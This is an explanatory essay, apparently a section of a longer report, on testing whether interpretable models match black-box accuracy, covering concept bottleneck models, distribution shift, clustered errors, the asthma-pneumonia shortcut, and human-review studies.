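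Foundation models may also help fit interpretable models. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a network that reads a training set and outputs the curves of an additive model in one pass. The network is opaque, but the hospital would use only the curves to make predictions. How someone found a good additive model does not matter for the question of whether one exists.

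Black-box models are improving quickly. In the 2025 results, RealMLP had the highest rating on the full benchmark. By October 2026, 16 foundation-model entries were at least 85 points ahead of it. In November, *Seldon TFM family* (2026) reported 109 entries, including a new version of LimiX-2 rated 1,998. A finding that an interpretable model matches the best available black box can therefore go out of date within months, but whether it is accurate enough for a stated purpose does not depend on the leaderboard.

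### Images

An additive model works on a table because each column means the same thing in every row. But the same pixel position may show lung in one X-ray and rib in the next, so a separate curve for each pixel would be of little use. Designers of interpretable image models usually let a deep network process the image and restrict only what happens afterwards.

In a *prototype network*, for example, the network compares parts of a new image with stored parts of training images, and the prediction is a weighted sum of the similarities. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe another design, the *concept bottleneck model*. It computes a prediction in two steps:

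image → concept values → prediction.

People label the training images with the concepts, which the network learns to estimate. If the second step is linear, the prediction is a weighted sum of the concept values. In an invented example, a network estimates values of 0.8 for "bone spurs" and 0.6 for "narrowed joint" from a knee X-ray. With weights of 2 and 3, the arthritis score is 2 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.6 = 3.4.

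A doctor can check the weights, as in a points score, and can look at the X-ray for bone spurs, but cannot follow how the network arrived at 0.8. In an ordinary points score, the inputs are facts such as age, recorded independently of the model. Here a black box supplies the inputs, so only the last step is interpretable in the same sense. The value for "bone spurs" may also carry information about something else in the image that helps the prediction.

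To measure how much the restriction reduces accuracy, the analyst should compare the interpretable network with an unrestricted one that has the same architecture up to the last step and uses the same images and earlier training. Comparing it with a larger network instead measures how much accuracy a hospital gives up by not buying the best product.

The non-inferiority test works as usual for comparing two fitted image networks. Rejecting a whole class of interpretable image models is much harder than rejecting the class of linear models or small trees, because the interpretable image models are also deep networks. A poor result for one concept bottleneck model is therefore weak evidence against concept bottleneck models in general.

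### A language model with a concept layer

In August 2026, Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs applied the idea to text with Steerling-8B, a *diffusion* language model with about eight billion parameters. Diffusion language models learn by restoring hidden words in a text, whereas most language models learn to predict the next word.

Training it required concept labels for a large amount of text, so the team built a labeling system called Atlas. Atlas collected hundreds of millions of free-form tags from documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and trained a model to apply them. The system labeled more than a trillion *tokens*, the words and word fragments that language models process.

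The concept layer sits between the main network and the final step, which scores every possible token. In an ordinary language model, the main network produces a list of numbers h for each position, and the score of token y is the product h · w_y, where w_y is a list of weights for that token. Steerling-8B divides h into parts. In outline,

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + r,

where v₁, v₂ and so on are directions that stand for concepts, the numbers a₁, a₂ and so on give the strength of each concept, and r is whatever the named concepts leave out. The score is then

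h · w_y = a₁(v₁ · w_y) + a₂(v₂ · w_y) + … + r · w_y.

Each term is the exact contribution of one concept to the score of a token. A user can change the output without retraining by raising or lowering a concept's strength.

Steerling-8B has the same limit as the image models. The concept layer holds 4% of the parameters, and the rest of the model, which determines the strengths, is as opaque as any other network. Part of the score also passes through r, which has no agreed meaning. A reader can follow the last step of Steerling-8B's computation but not the whole of it, unlike with a small decision tree.

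Madsen and colleagues made two kinds of comparison. In the more informative one, they trained families of smaller models with and without the concept layer, so that the models differed mainly in the layer itself. They did this for both diffusion models and ordinary next-word models, varying the amount of computing by a factor of about a thousand. Models with the concept layer performed slightly worse, and the gap did not grow with scale. As the models grew, they predicted the concepts more accurately and sent more of each prediction through them. The comparison does not show whether these results hold for much larger models.

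The other comparison was between Steerling-8B and open models of similar size. Its average benchmark score was within about 10% of theirs. The other models had used 2 to 16 times as much compute, which may explain some of the gap instead of interpretability. The test also leaves out the much larger models that a user might otherwise choose. A 10% margin is wide for a non-inferiority test, and nobody has related it to what a particular use requires.

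### Why one test cannot settle the question for a general-purpose model

A hospital's mortality model has one patient population and an agreed outcome, so its risk is well defined. People use a general-purpose language model to write code, summarize letters and get advice, and these tasks differ in their populations and in what counts as an error.

Which model has the higher average score across benchmarks can depend on how the benchmarks are weighted, and no single weighting is right for all users. Suppose an interpretable model scores 70 on summarizing and 50 on coding, and a black box scores 66 and 60. With equal weights, the black box leads 63 to 60. For a user whose work is three-quarters summarizing, the interpretable model leads 65 to 64.5.

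Log loss on ordinary text depends on the mixture of web pages, code and mathematics in the test data, so it is not a neutral alternative. A model that predicts text well may also give bad advice. Log loss also measures different quantities for different kinds of model, because a next-word model predicts each token from the ones before it, while a diffusion model predicts hidden tokens from whatever remains visible.

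A narrower task can be tested in the usual way. For example, a hospital that wants to find discharge letters mentioning a fall can label a few thousand letters, fit a linear model to word counts, and compare its errors with a language model's. The result would hold only for that task and those letters.

Research on ordinary networks may also change which models count as opaque. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are understandable, and estimated that about 90% of those in one open language model have one main function. Anthropic researchers reported in November that a neuron seldom contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time. If these findings hold widely, people may be able to read parts of a standard network without adding a concept layer. Calling the whole model interpretable would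 still require following how many neurons combine to produce one answer, which is much harder than understanding single neurons.

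## When held-out data differ from deployment

Nearly all the comparisons so far tested models on cases from the same source as the training data. (The heart-attack models were also tested on the next year's survey, which hardly changed their ranking.) Cecil and Mentch assume that all cases are drawn independently from one population P, and they define the risk and the set of best classes for P. A hospital that admits different patients has a different population, for which the test does not control any error rate. Such a difference between the population that supplied the data and the one in deployment is called a *distribution shift*. Collecting more held-out cases from P does not help, because it only makes the answer about P more precise.

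### A tie that depends on the mix of patients

Suppose a points score is wrong for 9% of patients at city hospitals and 19% at rural ones, while a neural network is wrong for 10% at both.

| | City | Rural | 90% city, 10% rural | 50% city, 50% rural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points score | 9% | 19% | 10% | 14% |
| Network | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

If the held-out data are 90% city patients and 10% rural patients, the two models tie, and with enough cases the points score passes a non-inferiority test at a margin of one percentage point. In a health service with equal numbers of city and rural patients, the same score makes four more errors per 100 patients than the network. If a fraction s of patients are rural, the score's error rate is 10s − 1 percentage points higher than the network's, so the models tie only when exactly 10% of patients are rural.

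An analyst who knows where each patient was treated can report the difference between the models separately for city and rural hospitals, then calculate the overall difference for any mix of the two. The rural estimate will be imprecise because only 100 of the 1,000 held-out patients are rural. If the models disagree on 21 of those 100, a nine-point difference has a standard error of about 4.5 points.

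A different score, fitted to equal numbers of city and rural patients, might still match the network on that mix.

### Three kinds of change

What an analyst can still learn from the old held-out data depends on what has changed:

- *Changed inputs* (covariate shift): the new hospital's patients are older, for example, but patients with the same recorded inputs have the same risk as before.
- *Changed outcome rates* (label shift): a disease becomes more common, but the people who have it show the same symptoms as before, and so do the people who don't.
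- *A changed relation between inputs and outcome* (concept shift): patients with the same inputs have a different risk, perhaps because of a new treatment.

When only the outcome rate changes, each model keeps its sensitivity (the share of sick patients it flags) and its specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). If a share π of patients is sick, the error rate is

π × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity).

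Suppose a readable model has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95%, and a network has 85% and 92%. When 10% of patients are sick, the readable model misclassifies 7.5% of patients and the network 8.7%. When 30% are sick, the readable model misclassifies 12.5% and the network 10.1%, so the network makes fewer errors. The two error rates are equal when one patient in six is sick. The hospital needs only the new rate of disease to calculate which model will make fewer errors.

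If the relation between inputs and outcome has changed in an unknown way, no calculation from old data can correct for it, and the hospital has to collect new outcomes. The hospital may also misjudge which kind of change it faces. For example, if rural patients die more often because intensive care is far away, and distance is not among the inputs, patients with identical inputs have different risks.

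### Reweighting for changed inputs

If only the inputs have changed, an analyst can estimate the difference in loss for the new population from the old held-out cases. Let p(x) be the frequency of inputs x in the old population and q(x) their frequency in the new one, and give each case the weight w(x) = q(x)/p(x). With D for the difference in loss between two fixed models, the expected difference in the new population Q is

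E_Q[D] = Σ q(x) E[D | x] = Σ p(x) w(x) E[D | x] = E_P[ w(X) D ].

The sums run over all possible inputs. The derivation can use the same E[D | x] for both populations because the relation between inputs and outcome has not changed. It also requires *overlap*, meaning that p(x) is above zero wherever q(x) is. If the new hospital treats children and the held-out data contain only adults, no weights can supply the missing cases.

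In the example with two kinds of hospital, the analyst can weight by location alone if the models' losses at each kind of hospital stay the same. To get from the 90/10 mix to equal shares, the analyst gives each city patient a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each rural patient a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weighted difference is then four points in the network's favor, which is the correct difference for equal shares.

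This correction makes the estimate less precise. If D has the same variance v for every case and the cases are independent, the weighted average Σwᵢ Dᵢ / Σwᵢ has a variance of

v × Σwᵢ² / (Σwᵢ)².

An unweighted average of m cases has a variance of v/m, so the weighted cases are worth only

m_eff = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

ordinary ones. For 900 city and 100 rural patients, this *effective sample size* is 360. If nine-tenths of the new patients were rural, it would be about 123, because the 100 rural patients would determine most of the result. A test on reweighted data therefore has less power.

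The analyst usually has to estimate the weights too. One method is to train a classifier to distinguish new patients from old ones, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives an old patient odds of 3 to 1 of being new, that patient's weight is 3. With 60 inputs, a classifier may separate the two groups almost perfectly, and nearly all the weight then falls on the few old patients who resemble the new ones. Capping the largest weights makes the estimate more stable, but the estimate then no longer describes the new population exactly.

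### A check that needs no outcomes

A hospital can limit the gap between two models before it knows any outcomes at the new site. With right-or-wrong losses, two models that make the same prediction for a patient have the same loss, so D is zero. If their predictions differ, D is at most 1 in either direction. Averaging over the new population gives

| R_Q(h) − R_Q(g) | ≤ P_Q( h(X) ≠ g(X) ).

The two error rates therefore differ by no more than the share of patients for whom the two models' predictions differ. This holds under any kind of shift, including a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome, because the argument doesn't depend on the outcome's distribution.

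For example, the hospital runs its additive model and its network on 5,000 new patients, and their predictions differ for 100 of them, or 2%. The one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the disagreement rate is about 2.3%. The hospital can therefore conclude, without looking at any outcomes, that the additive model is non-inferior to the network on these patients at a margin of three points.

The bound limits only the gap between the two models' error rates, so both models may still perform badly. If a new treatment has made both models' predictions wrong for 40% of patients, the models can still agree on 98% of all patients. The bound can also be loose. In the earlier example with 1,000 patients, the models disagreed on 6%, but their error rates differed by only 1.2 percentage points because each model was right in some of the cases where they disagreed.

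If the rate of disagreement is above the margin, the hospital can look up outcomes only for the patients on whom the models disagree, since the others contribute nothing to the difference. In a sample of 5,000 patients with 300 disagreements, those 300 outcomes give the same estimate of the difference as all 5,000 would.

The bound is slightly different for predicted probabilities. If h and g are two predicted probabilities and y is 0 or 1, the difference in squared error is (h − g)(h + g − 2y), and the second factor lies between −2 and 2. The gap in average squared error is therefore at most twice the average absolute difference between the predictions.

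### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

To detect that a model has become worse at a new site, a hospital needs some estimate of its accuracy there. Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, propose a way to get one from unlabeled cases, meaning cases whose outcomes nobody has recorded yet:

1. Set aside some labeled cases from the original population that served neither to train nor to test the model. For each one, record whether the model was right, along with signals from its output, such as the highest class probability and its lead over the runner-up.
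2. Fit a logistic regression that predicts from these signals whether the model is right.
3. Apply the regression to the original test cases and to the unlabeled cases from the new site. The average predicted probability of being right is the estimated accuracy for each group.
4. Run a non-inferiority test whose null hypothesis is that estimated accuracy at the new site is lower by more than a margin m.

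If the test rejects this hypothesis, the filter labels the model "suitable". Otherwise it labels the model "inconclusive", which can mean either that the model has become worse or that the sample is too small to show that it hasn't.

The filter assumes that the regression is still *calibrated* at the new site, so that the model is right on about 80% of the cases to which the regression gives a probability of 80%. A model that is confidently wrong about unfamiliar patients violates this assumption. Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee calibration without assuming something about how the populations differ. If the regression overstates accuracy by δ_test on the test cases and by δ_new at the new site, the filter needs the corrected margin

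m′ = m + δ_test − δ_new.

With a margin of three points and overstatements of one and four points, m′ is zero, so the hospital has to show that estimated accuracy has not fallen at all. Estimating δ_new requires a small labeled sample from the new site. (The paper's definition of δ has the opposite sign, but its formula for the margin fits the meaning used here.)

The experiments used the uncorrected margin, with m = 0 and a 5% level, on public data with real shifts. For satellite images from later years and other regions, the filter made the right decision in 91.9% of trials, and it wrongly classified the model as suitable in 1.8% of the trials where accuracy had fallen. For microscope images of cells from new experimental batches, the figures were 97.5% and 3.1%. Accuracy fell by more than three points in about 8,400 of the nearly 29,000 satellite trials, and the filter never classified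 the model as suitable in those cases. But the satellite trials reuse 46 sets of deployment images and three trained models, so they provide much weaker evidence than the same number of independent trials would.

Pouget and colleagues designed the filter for changes in inputs and exclude changes in outcome rates from its scope. The filter also checks only average accuracy, so a model can pass even if it becomes much less accurate for a small group of patients.

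The filter compares a model only with its own earlier performance, but a hospital could combine it with the disagreement bound. Suppose the network was 90% accurate in the original test, the filter indicates that its accuracy has fallen by at most three points, and the additive model disagrees with the network on at most 2% of new patients. The additive model is then at least 85% accurate on those patients. This conclusion is only as reliable as the calibration assumption.

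### Several records from one patient

In the experiment on 16 datasets, the test treated the Parkinsons data as 5,875 independent cases, but UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Parkinsons Telemonitoring* (2009) describes them as voice recordings from 42 people with early-stage Parkinson's disease who used a home device for six months. Each person contributed an average of 140 recordings.

Predicting symptom scores for patients in the training data is a different task from predicting them for new patients. If the analyst shuffles the rows before dividing them into ten folds, almost every test recording comes from someone with well over 100 recordings in the training data. A flexible model can then use age and sex to identify the patient and predict that patient's usual score. This is especially easy because the dataset's scores between clinic visits are linearly interpolated. If the folds are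 instead consecutive blocks of rows in a file sorted by patient, each test fold contains about four people, most of whom are absent from the training data.

Cecil and Mentch define the folds as consecutive blocks in their theory, but they may still have shuffled the rows in the experiment. The result suggests they didn't, because a forest that could recognize patients should have done well, and theirs did much worse than the linear model. The choice of features also complicates the comparison. The table has 22 columns, and Cecil and Mentch report 21 features, which is the number left after removing only the score to be predicted. If they used all 21, both models had access to the patient's number and a second symptom score. The total score includes the motor score, so a linear model could predict one from the other fairly well.

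The test statistic of −20.96 also overstates the evidence, whichever way the authors formed the folds. With m records per person and a correlation of ρ between the loss differences of any two records from the same person, the variance of the average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent records. For 140 records, the statistic would shrink as follows:

| Correlation ρ | Variance multiplied by | Statistic |
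|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −20.96 |
| 0.1 | 15 | −5.4 |
| 0.5 | 70 | −2.5 |
| 1 | 140 | −1.8 |

The test does not reject the linear class in any row, but if the statistic had been positive, the choice of ρ could have determined the result.

The analyst does not need to know ρ. *Beyond Point Estimates* (June 2026) gives a method that allows any pattern of dependence within a person, as long as different people are independent. For a difference in error rates, the squared standard error is

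SE² = Σᵢ ( Σⱼ (Dᵢⱼ − D̄) )² / N²,

where Dᵢⱼ is the difference in loss for record j of person i and N is the number of records. The formula adds up each person's deviations before squaring them. If the deviations within a person are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the result is close to the usual standard error. If they all point the same way, their sum is large and so is the standard error. The paper extends the method to sensitivity, specificity and other measures based on counts of right and wrong predictions.

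In simulations with 50 to 200 people and 100 to 300 records each, the method's 95% intervals contained the true value 91% to 96% of the time. Intervals that ignored the grouping of records by person contained it only 18% to 45% of the time when all of a person's records were strongly correlated, and 74% to 93% of the time when the correlation faded between records further apart in time.

The paper also applied the method to phone-sensor data from 30 people doing six activities, such as walking and sitting. A small random forest, trained on two of the people, scored 0.774 on the 25 reserved for the final test, against a benchmark of 0.755. The measure was the macro-F1 score, an average over activities that balances missed cases against false alarms. Treating the records as independent gave a standard error of 0.004 and a p-value below 0.001, so the forest seemed to beat the benchmark. Grouping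 them by person raised the standard error to 0.020 and the p-value to 0.18. In a pilot with three people, this forest was only 0.015 worse than a larger one, but in the final test it was 0.072 worse.

The method relies on a large number of groups. Its intervals were somewhat too narrow with 50 groups, so they may also be too narrow with 42 patients, each counted as a group. Thousands of patients from one hospital can show how two models compare at that hospital, but for a question about hospitals in general they count as a single group, which gives no information about how much the difference between the models varies from one hospital to the next.

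### Which kind of model loses less accuracy

Interpretable models might cope better with a shift because their restricted form keeps them from fitting accidental details of the training data, but it could also make them miss a relationship that becomes important at the new site. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody had systematically studied additive models under distribution shift before. Its November experiment compares LightGBM, a boosted-tree method, with an additive model that includes pair terms, so it doesn't show how additive models compare with deep networks.

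Dimitriadis and colleagues created changed inputs artificially. From each dataset they cut out a connected region of input values, trained both models on the cases outside it, and tested them on the cases inside. A search algorithm looked for regions where a simple model, usually one that averages the nearest training cases, would predict badly. They then measured how far R², the share of the variance that a model explains, fell below its value on an ordinary test set. R² is negative when a model predicts worse than a constant average, so it can fall by more than 1. These are six of the 22 datasets in the final comparison:

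| Dataset | R² lost by the additive model | R² lost by LightGBM |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of concrete | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| Noise from an airfoil | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Miami house prices | 0.76 | 1.22 |
| Laptop prices | 0.62 | 2.74 |
| Movement of a robot arm | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Errors in temperature forecasts | 0.87 | 0.20 |

The additive model lost less on 18 of the 22 datasets. On average it lost 0.25 less, with a 95% interval of 0.05 to 0.49. Two datasets, on laptop prices and treasury data, account for more than 60% of that average, and without them it falls to about 0.10. The evidence that the additive model loses less is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much less. If the datasets were independent and each model were equally likely to lose less, the additive model would lose less on 18 or more of the 22 only about 0.2% of the time.

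The design may have favored the additive model. Boosted trees predict a constant value between their splits, which is similar to averaging nearby cases, so regions where the averaging method predicts poorly may also be especially hard for trees. Dimitriadis and colleagues chose the averaging method because they expected it to bias the comparison least. They attribute the additive model's advantage to its smooth curves, although they set the weight of its roughness penalty to zero. A model whose performance drops less after the shift may still predict worse there, because it may have performed worse to begin with.

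The model is also less readable than many additive models because it includes a term for every pair of variables, so 20 variables produce 190 surfaces to inspect. But plotting the curves with the training data does show where a curve has no data to support it. In the concrete example, the curve for one ingredient bends sharply across a range that contains no training cases. If a hospital found a similar gap in a medical model and expected patients in that range, it would know that it needs more data before relying on the model there.

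Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), however, prove in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* that a single short rule list is easy to defeat by deliberately changing inputs. Suppose the first rule predicts "no" for anyone with a certain feature. Giving that feature to a sick patient who lacked it then produces a wrong prediction, whatever the later rules are. The damage grows with the share of positive cases. The worst change an attacker could pick is a much harsher test than a new mix of patients, and the theorem does not compare rule lists with networks, which can also be fooled this way.

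Hsu and colleagues also study how a small shift affects the Rashomon set. They assume that only the inputs change and that losses lie between 0 and 1. They measure the shift by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical populations and grows as they become easier to tell apart. If the divergence is at most ε²/8, every model whose risk is within ε/2 of the best in the old population is within ε of the best in the new one. This is because a shift of this size changes each model's risk by at most ε/4, so the gap between any two models' risks grows by at most ε/2.

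This guarantee covers only very small shifts. With ε equal to two percentage points, it allows the share of rural patients in the earlier example to rise from 10% to only about 10.3%. The change from 10% to 50% has a divergence of 0.37, which is too large for the theorem to apply. Even for the shifts it covers, the theorem only compares models with the best in their class, and all of them may perform worse after the shift.

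A large Rashomon set also has a more practical benefit. If a readable model starts to fail on some patients, the hospital can switch to another near-best model from the set without training a new one. By the disagreement bound, the replacement can do much better only if its predictions often differ from those of the failing model. In experiments with small decision trees, Hsu and colleagues attacked the best tree and found that the near-best trees whose predictions differed most from it kept the highest accuracy. For an ordinary shift, the hospital would still need some new outcomes to know which replacement works. Publishing many such trees also puts privacy at risk, because the researchers could reconstruct the training records more accurately as they obtained more, and more varied, trees.

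### Asthma and pneumonia

A person who can read a model may notice a problem that no held-out comparison would detect. The best-known case comes from a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks had an AUROC of about 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a rule-learning program trained on the same data found that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Rich Caruana and colleagues explain that patients with both conditions usually went straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

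The pattern was real, so it would also appear in held-out data, and a model that used it would have a lower loss. It would become dangerous only when doctors acted on the prediction. Sending patients with asthma home would take away the treatment that kept their risk low, so using the model would change the relation between inputs and outcome. The researchers chose logistic regression over the networks, partly because nobody could tell what similar patterns the networks had learned.

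Caruana and colleagues later fitted an additive model with pair terms to pneumonia data and found it about as accurate as the best black boxes. Its asthma term again lowered the predicted risk, but this time doctors could see the term and remove or change it. A test on held-out cases from the original data would count this correction against the interpretable model. If 5% of patients with asthma died and the corrected model predicts 12% for them, its expected squared error rises by 0.07², or about 0.005, per patient with asthma.

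Someone who reads a model may miss such a shortcut if they don't know enough medicine to find it surprising. Removing the asthma term may also not remove the effect, because related variables, such as asthma drugs, may still carry it. A hospital could fit an additive model only to look for shortcuts and then deploy a network, but the network may have learned different shortcuts.

Models with the same held-out score can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. For *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on artificial tasks that several rules could solve. Even models with perfect accuracy on familiar inputs could follow different rules on unfamiliar ones.

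Li and colleagues used only familiar inputs to predict which rule a model would follow, based on its attention patterns, which show how it weighs different parts of the input. But when they disabled these patterns, they found that a pattern could suppress the rule it predicted, so it was a useful warning sign rather than the cause. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) instead looked across five language tasks for internal features that help cause a model's answers. These features predicted whether an answer would be correct more reliably than other internal features did, especially after the data shifted.

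## From a test result to a deployment decision or a rule

A comparison gives the hospital an interval for the interpretable model's extra error. What the hospital should do next depends on where that interval lies relative to the margin. With a margin of 2 percentage points, there are four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Example of a 90% interval | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Parity within the margin | −1.1 to 1.5 points | This additive model loses less than 2 points, if it loses anything |
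| A difference above the margin | 2.2 to 4.8 points | This additive model loses more than the hospital can accept |
| A difference below the margin | 0.8 to 1.6 points | This additive model is worse, but by an acceptable amount |
| Inconclusive | −0.1 to 2.5 points | None of the above |

If the two models perform equally well, the hospital can choose between them on other grounds, such as which one its doctors can use better. But they may both perform poorly, so equal performance doesn't show that either is good enough to use.

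A difference above the margin is a good reason not to deploy the additive model the hospital fitted. It is evidence against additive models in general only if the fitted one performs nearly as well as the best of them. Before buying the network, the hospital can try another interpretable class, or a hybrid that uses the network for only some patients.

If the additive model's error is 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points higher, which is below the margin, it will make 160 to 320 more wrong predictions over 20,000 admissions a year. The hospital decided in advance that it could accept such a loss, so it may deploy the model, but it should publish the loss and not call the two models equal. Rudin proposed a rule that bans a black box if an interpretable model has the same level of performance. That rule also needs a margin, because without one a seller could escape the ban by collecting enough data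 to prove a difference of a tenth of a point.

A result is inconclusive when the interval contains the margin, even if it excludes zero. The hospital should then collect more cases if it can. If it has to choose now, the choice depends on how much it expects to gain from a readable model and on who has the burden of proof.

### Errors that a reader can catch

Suppose doctors review every prediction before acting on it. Let e be the model's error rate, c the share of its errors that the doctors correct, and f the share of its correct predictions that they wrongly overturn. The error rate after review is

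e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f.

In the earlier example, the network had an error rate of 10.0% and the additive model 11.2%. The review rates in this table are invented:

| Model | Errors before review, per 1,000 | Errors caught | Correct predictions overturned | Errors after review, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 100 | 10% | 1% | 99 |
| Additive model | 112 | 25% | 1% | 93 |
| Additive model, with more overturned | 112 | 25% | 2% | 102 |

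In the second row, the less accurate model leads to about 120 fewer errors a year at a hospital with 20,000 admissions. In the third, the doctors catch just as many errors but overrule correct predictions slightly more often, and the hospital has about 55 more errors a year than with the network. Correct predictions are about eight times as common as errors here, so a small rise in the share of correct predictions overruled cancels a large rise in the share of errors caught.

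If every error does the same harm, the expected harm is the last column times the harm per error. Otherwise the hospital should calculate missed deaths and false alarms separately and weight each by the harm it does. It should also count the doctors' time.

The hospital can use the same formula to justify a margin. With the review rates in the first two rows, the additive model leads to fewer final errors if its error rate is below about 12.0%, which is 2.0 points above the network's. The test didn't rule out a gap as large as 2.5 points, at which the additive model would lead to 102.5 errors per 1,000 after review. The additive model is the better choice on the best estimate, but the hospital can't be confident of that.

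Equal accuracy settles the choice in favor of the interpretable model only if reading the model reduces the total harm after review. If both models have an error rate of 10%, the share of errors that reviewers catch must rise by more than nine times as much as the share of correct predictions they overturn. A hospital that wants to be confident of a benefit needs a larger improvement, because the interpretable model can be less accurate and still fall within the margin for parity. If the data are consistent with a loss of 1.5 points, the benefit of reading the model has to be at least 1.5 points.

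Interpretable models have some benefits even if no doctor catches an error. Rudin points out that people make typing mistakes when they enter data. If each input has a 1% chance of being wrong, a form with 130 inputs contains at least one mistake about 73% of the time, and a form with three inputs only 3% of the time. A held-out comparison includes this effect only if the test records contain the same mistakes. Rudin also notes that COMPAS does not account for how serious the current crime is. Some judges may not know this, but they could allow for it if they could see which inputs the model uses.

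### Experiments on how people use models

People can catch fewer errors when they can read a model, according to the best-known experiments on the question. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked 3,800 people across several preregistered experiments to estimate New York apartment prices with help from a linear model. The model used either two or eight inputs, and participants either saw its formula or didn't, but its predictions were the same in all conditions.

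People who saw the short formula were better at working out what the model would predict, but they did not follow its predictions more closely than other participants. Those who saw a formula were also worse at noticing and correcting large mistakes, such as an inflated price for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers think the formula gave people too much to look at, which distracted them from the odd input. In the hospital's calculation, this would mean a lower c for the readable model.

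Doctors also have trouble noticing a model's errors when its predictions come with explanations. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Without help, the clinicians diagnosed 73% correctly. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered this by 11.3 percentage points. When the clinicians also saw which parts of the X-ray the model relied on, the drop was 9.1 points, a difference that could be due to chance. The study tested explanations of a black box, so it doesn't show how doctors would do with a points score.

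Human review of a model's predictions does not always improve them. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. If a model is more accurate than the people who review its predictions, many of their corrections will be mistakes.

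These results seriously weaken the claim that a readable model improves each decision. They are less relevant to what experts can do before deployment, when they have time to study the whole model. The participants who estimated prices were laypeople recruited online, and they could not repair the model. INFORMS reports that engineers in Rudin's manhole project in New York could not make sense of the black box's recommendations, and that the black-box models failed in practice. In another of Rudin's projects, researchers found that a black box for predicting breast cancer relied heavily on differences between the left and right breast, so they built a much simpler model around that comparison. It performed nearly as well. These are an advocate's own examples, and neither comes from a controlled experiment.

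A hospital can measure how often its doctors catch wrong predictions and overturn correct ones by randomly assigning them to work with one model or the other. To detect a rise in the share of wrong predictions caught from 10% to 25% with 80% power, it needs about 100 wrong predictions per group. To detect a rise in the share of correct predictions overturned from 1% to 2%, it needs about 2,300 correct predictions per group. It needs more of both if each doctor judges many cases, because one doctor's judgments are not independent of each other. A small study could therefore detect that doctors catch more errors with a readable model but fail to detect a greater harm from the correct predictions they overturn.

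### Accuracy before explanation

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that medicine should not give up accuracy for explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they are still unsure why lithium stabilizes mood. They had good reason to use both drugs because they had evidence that the drugs helped. London thinks hospitals should judge predictive models the same way, by checking how accurate and reliable they are for a specific task. He also warns that an explanation can give doctors false confidence, because they may mistake a correlation in the data for a cause.

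London's objection applies when the interpretable model is less accurate. If a test has shown parity within a small margin, the hospital loses little or no accuracy by choosing the interpretable model, so the objection gives it no reason to prefer the network.

The comparison with drugs also supports a stricter test than held-out accuracy. Drug trials measure what happens to patients who take the drug, while a held-out comparison only measures predictions on old records. The pneumonia model that gave asthma patients a low risk would have passed that comparison. Someone who accepts London's argument should therefore want a trial of both models in use. Without such a trial, the interpretable model has a safeguard that the network lacks, because doctors can see the asthma term and remove it.

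### Who has to prove what

Rudin's rule allows a black box only if its seller shows that the interpretable model performs worse, whereas an accuracy-first rule allows the interpretable model only if its supporters show that any loss in performance is smaller than the margin.

The hospital's inconclusive result, from 1,000 patients at the 5% level, leads to opposite decisions under these rules. The interval of −0.1 to 2.5 points includes zero, so the seller has not shown that the additive model is worse, and the hospital deploys it under Rudin's rule. The interval also includes the 2-point margin, so supporters of the additive model have not shown that its loss is acceptable, and the hospital deploys the network under the accuracy-first rule.

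Under Rudin's rule, the seller of a black-box model benefits from fitting the interpretable model badly, while under the accuracy-first rule, supporters of the interpretable model benefit from comparing it with a weak black-box model. A regulator can reduce both problems by letting each side fit its own model and having an independent body run the test.

A seller can't prove that it meets Rudin's rule, taken literally, because it can't examine every interpretable model of every form. A workable version would specify which model classes the seller has to search and how thoroughly. Rudin accepts that the rule could discourage companies from useful work if regulators applied it too broadly, and suggests paying the creators of public models a lump sum instead of license fees.

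Who bears the burden of proof should probably depend on how the model is used. In criminal justice, it makes sense to put the burden on those who want to use the black box, because a defendant may need to contest the reasons for a prediction and can't if nobody knows them. In intensive care, staff may have no time to read a model's reasoning when an alarm sounds. A readable model then loses most of its benefit and the accuracy-first rule is more reasonable, although experts could still inspect the model beforehand.

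### Equal accuracy, different patients

Even if two models have the same error rate, the choice between them matters to some patients. In the hospital example, the additive model and the network gave different predictions for 60 of 1,000 patients. If their error rates were equal, each model would be right for about 30 of those 60. The hospital can't use the average error rate to decide which group of 30 should get the correct predictions.

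The same thing happens between two copies of one network. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained networks on five kinds of medical images, including X-rays and breast ultrasounds. They trained 50 networks for each of 20 combinations of dataset and architecture, varying only the random starting values of the last layer within each group. Their test could distinguish only two of these 1,000 networks from the best network in the same group.

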